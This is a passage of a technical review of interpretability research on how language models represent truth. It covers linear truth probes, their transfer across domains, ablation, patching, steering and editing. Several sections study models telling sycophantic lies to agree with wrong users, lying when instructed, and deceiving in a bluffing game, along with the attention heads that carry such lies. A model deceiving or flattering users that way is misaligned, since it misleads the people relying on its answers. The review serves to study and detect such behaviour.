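A linear probe can't yet use this, because different wrong pairs leave remainders that point in different directions. The next step, normalization, rescales every vector to the same length, here 1. Suppose each vector also has a fixed component of length 1, whatever the sequence. After rescaling, this component is 1 in a true sequence and 1/√5, about 0.45, in a false one, so a probe can separate the two using the fixed component alone. Rescaling also raises the probability the model gives to its memorised answer for x′ when the sequence started with a true pair.

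Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version with learned embeddings and attention on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the sequences true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted the right attribute even when a sequence began with a false statement. A linear code for truth appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the right attribute after a false statement. Small transformers with MLP layers went through the same two phases when trained on natural-language facts.

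Llama-3-8B's behavior fits the hypothesis. When completing a factual sentence, the model was about 4.5 times less likely to give the right answer after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to layer 11 made the right answer more probable again, even after false sentences.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their own models on only one kind of fact, so the study doesn't show whether several kinds would share a direction. Their explanation implies that a shared direction should form where different kinds of truth tend to appear together in the training text. An error about geography may well predict an error about chemistry, but it is less obvious that either predicts whether an assistant will give in to a user who is wrong.

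### Correctness probes that do not transfer

The evidence for a single direction is weaker for the correctness of answers than for the truth of statements. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Neither a probe trained on six of the datasets together nor the best weighted sum of six separate probes worked well on the seventh.

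When Azizian and colleagues added an L1 penalty, the probes for different datasets used almost entirely different coordinates of the residual stream. They take this as further evidence of separate directions. But an L1 penalty selects more or less arbitrarily among correlated coordinates, as it did with the H-Neurons, so some of this difference would appear even if the datasets shared a signal.

*Correctness Is a Direction* reports similar results for candidate answers taken from datasets. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science questions (ARC), high-school biology (MMLU) and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines below 0.15. A small cosine doesn't rule out transfer, though. The ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA, but on related MMLU subjects it beat the model's own probabilities by 6 to 20 points.

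In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better than probes trained on one. They suggested that a universal truth direction may exist.

Difficulty also limits transfer within a single subject. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced truth directions almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

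### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are right. In their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", a model has some truth directions that work across all domains, some that work in only one, and others in between.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
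- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, where the model's reply says whether an action is wrong.

For the first four, the prompt was a request for a fact and the reply was a true or false claim from the dataset. The labels therefore mark whether a supplied statement was true, not whether the model chose to lie.

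Two more datasets concern lying. In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then gets the question again, with a biography of an expert user who names an answer. The model tells a sycophantic lie when it drops its original answer in favour of the user's. In the honest cases, the user names the answer the model already gave. Lies can't be identified by agreement alone, because the model agrees with the user in both cases.

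The "expectation-inverted" dataset puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label every true statement a lie and every false statement honest.

Ying and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of each reply and trained a logistic regression probe on them.

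| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

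A probe trained to call true statements lies should score below chance, as in the 0.28 result. The factual probes' score of about 0.55 on the inverted data is more surprising. If they still tracked factual truth, they would have scored far below 0.5. Their near-chance score means that they track neither factual truth nor the study's idea of honesty on this data.

### Why ordinary angles mislead

The usual cosine between two probes gives every dimension of the activations the same weight. In Llama-3.3-70B the residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies in fewer than 100 of them. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the dimensions by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

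cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But their weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second coordinate varies so little that the two probes give almost identical scores.

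Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) better than the ordinary cosine did (R² = 0.56). Azizian and colleagues had used the ordinary cosine, which correlated with transfer at only 0.59 in their data.

The near-perfect fit follows largely from how the weighted cosine is defined. The term w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's must also classify well. The formula explains why near-perpendicular probes can transfer, but not why the model represents some kinds of truth alike and others differently.

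### What a joint probe shows

Since one probe trained on all the domains worked on each of them, Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that probes trained on a single domain miss them. A probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists. In Vicidomini's experiment, for example, the plain-statement direction failed completely on negated statements, although the general direction worked on them.

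A joint probe can succeed even when the domains share no signal. Suppose that truth shifts only the first coordinate in one dataset and only the second in another. A probe trained on one dataset performs at chance on the other, but a joint probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both. With ten domains whose truth directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the joint direction would capture 1/√10, or about a third, of the shift in each. If the full shift in each domain were 8 noise standard deviations, the joint probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.96.

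Azizian and colleagues' results look like this second case. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, and both did slightly worse than a probe made for the dataset being tested. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could also be a sum of specific ones. It would still be general by their definition, which includes any direction that works in every domain.

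The difference matters in a new domain, where a shared signal should still be readable but a sum of known directions may not work. The general direction has passed a test of this kind for factual statements. Bürger and colleagues fitted their method to simple statements, plain and negated, and it then reached 95% accuracy at recognising lies that models told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. There is no comparable result for a direction that covers sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies without being trained on them.

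The joint probe may also have learned to detect replies that break the user's instruction, rather than dishonest ones. The replies labelled as lies are false claims in the factual datasets, where the user asks for a fact, and true claims in the inverted dataset, where the user asks for dishonesty. Both break the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion between truth and compliance in earlier probes. Compliance can't explain the joint probe's success on sycophancy, but a probe fitted to several datasets can use a different cue in each.

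### Specific directions behind good transfer

Good transfer between datasets is equally weak evidence that there are no dataset-specific truth directions. Suppose truth shifts the activations by (1, 1, 0) in dataset A and by (1, 0, 1) in dataset B. A probe trained on either dataset works on the other because both shifts include the first coordinate. But the second coordinate carries truth only in A, and the third only in B. Finding these dataset-specific parts requires removing the shared one.

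Ying and colleagues used a staged version of INLP. They first ran it on all the domains together and got five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on a benchmark about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others.

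INLP can leave parts of a signal behind, so some of these "specific" directions could be remnants of a general one. A probe for such a remnant might fail in other domains because it depends on the noise in its own.

The LEACE results are stronger evidence against a single shared direction. After Ying and colleagues erased the truth signal for one domain, new linear probes still worked perfectly on the others. If two domains had the same difference between their true and false averages, erasing it for one would have erased it for the other, and probes would have failed on both. The domains' truth signals therefore can't all lie along a single line. A poor estimate of the direction could have left some signal behind, but this is unlikely to explain perfect scores when the data vary in so few dimensions.

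After erasure, the remaining probes still transferred to some domains but not others. This is evidence that some directions serve several kinds of truth but not all.

### Steering with general and specific directions

A direction that detects truth well may still have little influence on the model's output. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They added a multiple of each direction at layer 15 and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

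These effects were small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest when the model already gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and almost absent when it didn't, so steering did little to correct mistakes.

The comparison favours the specific directions, as Ying and colleagues point out, because the questions test factual knowledge, most of the specific directions come from factual data, and the general direction mixes in sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. A fairer conclusion is that a direction steers best on the kind of truth it came from.

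Marks and Tegmark's much larger effects don't contradict this. They used a direction derived from other factual statements to change how a model judged a statement in its prompt, while Ying and colleagues tried to change which answer a model would recall. Models may use information about truth differently in these two tasks.

### Base and chat models

Training a model to be an assistant seems to separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth. On sycophantic lies, the probes' scores fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe directions for sycophancy and factual truth were also more alike in the base models. Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the probes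 were more strongly regularized.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because assistant training changes both the behaviour and the representation. Either change could cause the other, or both could result from training that rewards agreement. Even in the base models, 0.74 is a weak result, so some of the difference between sycophancy and factual error exists before assistant training.

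### Several directions for a single kind of truth

A model may use several dimensions to represent even one kind of truth. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of perpendicular directions that all affect a model's factual judgements. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They used an optimiser to search for directions that changed "No" to "Yes" on false statements when added and "Yes" to "No" on true statements when removed, without changing the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. All combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a "truth cone".

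Yu and colleagues tested each cone by drawing random directions from it and measuring how often removing a direction made the model give the wrong answer to a true statement. The table shows the percentages for cones of one to five dimensions.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
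| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

They conclude that at least five dimensions affect truth judgements in the larger models. However, some directions in the cones may control the answer without encoding whether the statement is true, because the optimiser chose them by their effect on the words "Yes" and "No". Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish these directions from ones that encode truth, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No". Removing a direction also sets the activations' component along it to zero rather than to its average. If that component is normally large for both true and false statements, this shifts the activations a long way and could change the answer without removing any information about truth.

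Vicidomini proposes that the number of dimensions depends on what the model knows, with familiar facts concentrated along one axis and unfamiliar ones more spread out. The evidence is the gap in AUROC between the main axis and a full linear probe, and this gap is only an indirect measure of the number of dimensions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.051 on well-known facts and 0.062 on the CounterFact dataset, where the model could complete only 32% of the facts. That difference is small, given how much less the model knew about the facts in CounterFact.

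Vicidomini also compared 14 small models on CounterFact and reports that, within a family of models, the gap shrinks as knowledge grows. The figures support this for two Llama models but not for every family:

| Model | Facts completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.007 |
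| Gemma-2-2B, base | 36% | 0.098 |

Mixing kinds of fact had a much larger effect than lack of knowledge. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 0.203. The angles between the axes for different categories of fact were also similar across all 14 models, so the differences between the axes are unlikely to be just noise. These results fit Ying and colleagues' account of overlapping directions better than they fit the idea that the number of dimensions depends on knowledge.

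### Directions that turn from layer to layer

Instructing a model to lie changes its truth direction after the early layers. In *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged true and false statements under instructions either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, Yang and colleagues calculated a truth direction for each instruction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they moved apart, became perpendicular and ended up almost opposite.

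The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction. It also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's wrong opinion, or given a role, such as salesperson, with a reason to deceive. It did not appear in hallucination, where true and false statements were less clearly separated to begin with. The pattern is not specific to deception, because it also appeared when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint, with left and right in place of true and false.

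Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the truth direction. Two fixed directions would produce the same picture. Let f encode whether the statement is true and o encode whether the model is about to answer "True". When the model is honest, the true and false averages differ by af + bo, where a and b are the strengths of the two signals. When it lies, the answers swap and the difference becomes af − bo. If f and o are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the two differences is

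(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This is the same formula as for negation. Early in the network, before the model has computed its answer, b is small and the cosine is near 1. The cosine reaches 0 when the two signals are equally strong and approaches −1 as the answer signal dominates. On this account nothing rotates, and a probe that reads only f would work at any layer where a is not too small.

The same arithmetic could explain why Ying and colleagues' factual probes scored near chance on expectation-inverted statements. Let o now stand for whether the reply fits the request. In the ordinary data, true replies fit the request and false ones don't, so a factual probe learns a mixture of f and o. In the inverted data, f and o move the probe's score in opposite directions, and they cancel if they are about equally strong at layer 33.

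Yang and colleagues investigated the cause by patching, copying the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Patching a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in both the model's answers and the truth direction, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, but not that the change in the truth direction makes the model lie.

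A probe trained on both conditions could test whether f is still present in the later layers when a model lies. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, such a probe could still decode the secret bit when the model lied.

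## What switching components off shows, and what it means for editing

Ablation, patching and steering support different conclusions about whether a model uses a signal. If ablating a component changes the model's answers, those answers depended on that component. Patching tests whether a component can carry the difference between two runs into the answer. Steering adds a vector that the model did not compute, so its success shows only that intervening at that point can change the answer.

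All of these methods can give a wrong picture of where honesty-related information is located. Ablation can miss a component when another one holds the same information, as in Jiang's example of a layer that stores a quantity twice. Steering can work at a place the model doesn't normally use to judge truth.

### Suppressing "truth neurons"

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that cause a model to prefer right answers. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions with one right and one wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order, and asked for the letter of the right one.

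They scored neurons in both the MLP and attention layers by integrated gradients. Let p be the probability of a letter, k the neuron's activation on the real prompt and k₀ its activation on a baseline input. The neuron's attribution is

(k − k₀) ∫₀¹ p′(k₀ + α(k − k₀)) dα

where p′ is the rate at which p changes with the activation. If everything else stayed fixed, this would equal p(k) − p(k₀), the probability that the neuron adds. Following the whole path matters because a neuron that has already pushed p close to 1 has almost no measurable effect at the end of it. A neuron's score is its attribution for the right letter minus its attribution for the wrong one, so a neuron that makes both letters more likely gains little.

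Li, Cao and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly. On each question they kept the neurons that scored above t% of the highest score, and then they kept those that passed on at least 40% of the questions. On a separate half of the data, they tested whether each remaining neuron's average score was above zero. Finally they set the surviving neurons to zero and measured accuracy, in percent:

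| Model | Neurons off | TruthfulQA | Same, random neurons off | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 → 58.59 | 65.91 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 → 49.90 | 55.47 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 → 49.38 | 51.42 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 → 43.31 | 62.10 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
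| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 → 50.04 | 58.46 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 → 49.35 | 61.85 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

The effect on TruthfulQA was largest in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off its 37 truth neurons, fewer than one in ten thousand of its neurons, lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed accuracy by less than one point in every model.

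The size of these effects depends partly on tuning. Li, Cao and colleagues started with t = 20 and adjusted it for each model until suppression made a noticeable difference without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values ranged from 1 to 25. Tuning can't explain a fall of 19 points when suppressing random neurons has almost no effect, but it means the researchers largely chose how many neurons to count as truth neurons in each model.

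### Truth or the letters A and B

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. OLMo-2-7B scored 50.76% before any neurons were switched off, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, and its fall to 49.38% shows very little even though it is statistically significant. Three other models fell to within one percentage point of 50%. A model would score this if it could no longer recognise the truth, but also if it answered "A" every time.

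The score of 43.31% for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret because it is below the 50% that a model with no information about the answers would get by guessing. Either suppressing the neurons sometimes stopped the model from giving a valid letter, or the model could still tell the answers apart and tended to choose the false one. In the second case, the truth signal remained after the neurons were suppressed.

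Some of these neurons may help the model pick a letter without helping it judge truth. To answer, a model has to identify the right text and then find its letter. A neuron that favours "A" would not pass the filters, because A is wrong about half the time. But a neuron that connects the chosen text to its letter would make the right letter more likely on every question the model gets right, so it could pass every filter.

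The transfer results don't rule this out, because the models also answered TriviaQA and MMLU with letters. In Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points on TriviaQA, which used the same two-option layout as TruthfulQA, and by at most 3 points on MMLU, which has four options. Neurons tied to the two-option layout would produce this pattern. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA but fell on MMLU almost to the 25% expected from guessing. That looks more like general damage from switching off 655 neurons, but neither transfer test included a control that switched off random neurons. Asking the models to answer in their own words would distinguish judging an answer from choosing a letter better than another multiple-choice dataset would.

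### Attention heads and instructed lies

Studies of lying have looked mainly at attention heads. In an early example, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) prompted Llama-2-70B-chat to lie about whether simple statements were true. They used only statements that a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. With a suitable prompt, the model was right less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model must have used information about which statements were true.

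Campbell and colleagues then ran the model under an honest prompt and copied attention outputs from the last 25 tokens of that run into the run where it was prompted to lie. Copying the outputs of five layers, 19 to 23, raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then left out one of the 320 heads in those layers at a time, and accuracy on 50 statements fell for 46 of them. Copying only those 46 heads gave 83% correct answers on the full set of science facts, compared with 64% for all 320. They suspect that some of the other heads work against the change.

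The 46 heads are 0.9% of the model's total. They are sufficient for most of the effect on that topic, but the search could not have shown that they are the only such set. With 50 statements, the search detects a head only if leaving it out flips at least one answer, so it would miss many small contributions. And if two heads carry the same information, leaving out either one alone changes nothing, so the search misses both.

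Campbell and colleagues chose the heads with one lying prompt and one topic, then tried them on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Condition | Science facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | 96.2 | 83.9 | 98.4 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 64.8 |
| Original lying prompt | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 15.1 |
| The same, 46 heads patched | 83.0 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
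| Prompt to answer inaccurately | 2.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 29.5 |
| The same, 46 heads patched | 44.0 | 52.7 | 29.5 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |

Patching worked much better with other combinations of lying prompt and opening to the model's reply. One combination brought every topic to within five points of the honest model, so the heads matter beyond the 50 statements used to select them. But patching them restored honesty almost completely under one wording and less than half of it under another, so they don't account for everything that makes the model lie.

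Huan and colleagues zeroed heads rather than patching them. They searched greedily, finding the head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal reduced lying most, then keeping it off while they looked for the best second head, and so on. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly and almost always lied about when told to. Zeroing twelve heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate. In the two layers they examined head by head, zeroing most heads made almost no difference. A model told to invent an answer about Jeff Bezos had described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it described the founder of Amazon.

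### Knowing the truth or obeying the instruction

Patching from an honest run on the same statement can't show whether these heads hold knowledge of what is true or implement the instruction to lie. The honest run contains both an honest instruction and, by its later layers, the correct answer, and copying either into the lying run could make the model answer truthfully. Copying from an honest run on a different statement would separate the two explanations. If the heads carry the instruction, the model should judge the statement in its own prompt correctly, but if they carry the answer, it should give the verdict for the other statement.

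Zeroing gives a clearer result because it adds no information. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the right capital with 12 heads switched off, its knowledge of the capital must have reached the output without them. So the model needs the heads that Huan and colleagues found to tell the lie, but it doesn't store the truth in them, or at least not only there.

Other experiments in the same study support this. A chat model's prompt contains a few formatting tokens, which carry no content, between the user's question and the model's reply. Zeroing the MLP outputs at these tokens, five layers at a time within roughly the first 15, made the lying model revert to the truth but had little effect on a model that was answering honestly. Information passes to these tokens from the subject of the question and from words such as "lie" around layers 10 to 12, then from these tokens to the final token around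 layer 13. Huan and colleagues also decoded the intermediate layers as if they were the output. In their example about Australia, the late-layer predictions favoured Canberra at the question mark, shifted between wrong cities at the formatting tokens, and settled on Melbourne at the end.

This is good evidence that instructed lying takes extra steps after the model has retrieved the right answer, but weaker evidence that those steps are specific to lying. The honest condition had no special instruction, so heads that pass on any unusual instruction would also look like lying heads. Zeroing the same 12 heads while asking for an answer in French, for example, would test this. Yang and colleagues found that describing a scene from someone else's viewpoint turns the left–right direction much as an instruction to lie turns the truth direction, which is a reason to suspect a more general mechanism.

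Different heads may take part in judging truth. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes "True/False heads" that activate when a model judges whether a statement is true. Campbell and colleagues used a form of LEACE to erase truth information from five layers at a time, and the model's accuracy changed most when they erased it from layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. Layers 19 to 23 are also where patching reversed the lies. The model may therefore combine the truth of the statement with the instruction in those layers. If so, there is no single answer to whether they hold one or the other.

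The two earlier studies examined lies that models were instructed to tell. *The Point of No Return* (2026) applies the same approach to lies that arise in a model's reasoning. It selects the smallest set of attention heads whose patching at least halves the probability of deception in a bluffing game, then tests the same set in four other environments. The comparisons include patching an equal number of random heads, patching random heads from the same layers, and patching the selected heads with activations from unrelated deceptive runs. The last comparison tests whether the effect requires information from an honest run or whether any disruption of those heads would produce it, which neither earlier study tested.

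### Steering a few heads towards the truth

The practice of making a model more truthful by intervening on a few attention heads goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), or ITI. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many probes were at chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate. A single probe on all the heads together was 84.4% accurate, only slightly better than the best head alone. How much the other heads add is unclear, because the joint probe had 131,072 coordinates and fewer than 5,000 training examples, and may have been fitting noise.

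ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and steers the top K, 48 in the main experiments. In each selected head it adds a vector along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers:

change to the residual stream = α Σ_h Q_h σ_h θ_h

Here θ_h is the direction in head h, σ_h the standard deviation of the activations along it, α the strength, and Q_h the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. ITI makes this change at every token the model generates.

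The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and from 30.5% to 42.3% for LLaMA-7B itself. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the probes' own directions raised it only to 34.8%, and steering along random directions to 31.2%. Steering all the heads gave 35.4%, which Li, Patel and colleagues took as evidence for keeping interventions sparse. When both methods used 5% of the questions, prompting with a few example answers scored 49.5% and ITI scored 43.5%.

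No term in ITI's formula depends on the question, so it adds one fixed vector to each affected layer, however many heads it selects. Li, Patel and colleagues showed how to build these vectors permanently into the model's bias terms. A fixed vector contains no information about which answer is right. It can make the model rely more on what it already represents, or make it more sceptical, which is a good strategy on a dataset of common misconceptions.

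Later work mainly uses ITI as a baseline and as a method to improve. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) compares against it. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) probes single heads as ITI does, but to detect whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text, and proposes that related models inherit the same "truthful heads". *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) links a small set of heads to overconfident errors and switches off that same set for every input.

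Choosing heads by probe accuracy has worked less well. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied ITI to five instructions about the form of an answer, such as avoiding commas. In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads classified the 40 validation examples perfectly, so the choice of 48 depended on how the software broke ties. When the instruction was to end with a fixed phrase, 650 heads were perfect, but the steered model succeeded 0.0% of the time. Formatting is much easier to detect than truth, and ITI's probes on TruthfulQA were far from perfect. But the result shows that a signal can be readable in more than half the heads even when steering heads chosen this way gives no control. *COMPASS* (2026) makes the same criticism in work on mathematics, and selects heads by how much their contribution shifts the next token towards ones that precede correct answers. Steering only those heads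 improved accuracy in three models.

### Random heads can work as well

If truthfulness were located in the heads with the best probes, steering other heads should have less effect. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by steering 16 heads in Alpaca-7B. At first the prediction held, as ITI's vectors worked much better at the heads with the best probes than at random ones, where they often had no noticeable effect.

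But ITI computes its vector from the same activations as its probes. In a head where the probe fails, the difference between the true and false averages is mostly noise, so the vector is bad whether or not the head would be a good place to intervene. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the edits on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers, to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. In each layer the trained edit adds

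⟨a, o⟩ W b

to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W maps them into the stream, and a and b are learned. The vector b may be non-zero only for the chosen heads.

Trained edits to the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy worked about as well as an edit with no restriction on the heads. Trained edits to random heads did too, even on the same random heads where ITI had failed. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

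They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that the model encodes a behaviour at that place. This is a serious problem for the claim that truthfulness sits in ITI's heads. The single-head result has a few limitations, though. The edit writes to only one head, but its strength, ⟨a, o⟩, can depend on every head in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit may use a signal spread over 32 heads. The edits were also trained on 60% of the TruthfulQA questions and could have learned a cautious style of answer that suits the rest. The best-probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of given answers, so these heads may still be special for reading the signal, as ITI's probes suggested.

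### Why a fact can be edited where it isn't stored

Earlier work on single facts had already found the same gap between locating information and controlling it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate facts, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that correctly completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject's tokens so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. They then restore the original activations at a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

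Hase and colleagues compared each layer's tracing effect for 652 facts with how well they could replace the fact at that layer using ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, tracing effect and editing success were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13).

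ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. Their experiments with less uniform editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, partly answer this objection. Averaged over all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so.

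For example, suppose that three components each add +1 to the residual stream for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The model outputs "true" if the total is positive.

| Edit | Total if true | Total if false | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | both right |
| Zero one component | 2 | −2 | both right |
| Zero all three | 0 | 0 | no information |
| Add 4 at one component | 7 | 1 | always "true" |
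| Add 4 at a component that carries no y | 7 | 1 | always "true" |

Removing the signal requires editing every copy, but a single large enough push can override it from any component that feeds the total, even one that never carried the signal. Real edits are less crude, since ROME's edit depends on the subject and Wang and Veitch's edit depends on the heads' outputs, but the same asymmetry applies. It explains why steering is weak evidence about where the signal is located, and why ablation is better evidence when it has an effect.

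In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether such edits change a model's knowledge at all. The knowledge neuron thesis holds that a fact is stored in a handful of MLP neurons. When they applied its search method to grammar, they found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these", both as sharply localised as any fact. Yet zeroing one of these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is not itself plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. For facts, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

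Niu and colleagues accept Hase and colleagues' tracing results but disagree about what they imply for editing. They think understanding a mechanism will help people edit it once they study the whole circuit, including attention, rather than just the MLP weights. Wang and Veitch's later result makes that less certain, because they edited attention heads and the location still hardly mattered. But it doesn't refute Niu and colleagues' view, because a few heads chosen by probe accuracy are not a whole circuit.

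### How much to change and how far an edit reaches

The number of parts an edit has to change depends on its goal. Pushing a model towards truthful answers may require changing only one head, whether the signal is sparse or distributed. To remove a signal, an editor needs to know whether it is redundant. Zeroing 12 heads would be enough if they were an exclusive set, but if they were only a sufficient set, the model could keep using other copies of the signal, and further training could strengthen those copies. A signal that is spread over thousands of neurons but lies along one direction is easy to remove from a layer by projection, although this changes every neuron's input in later layers.

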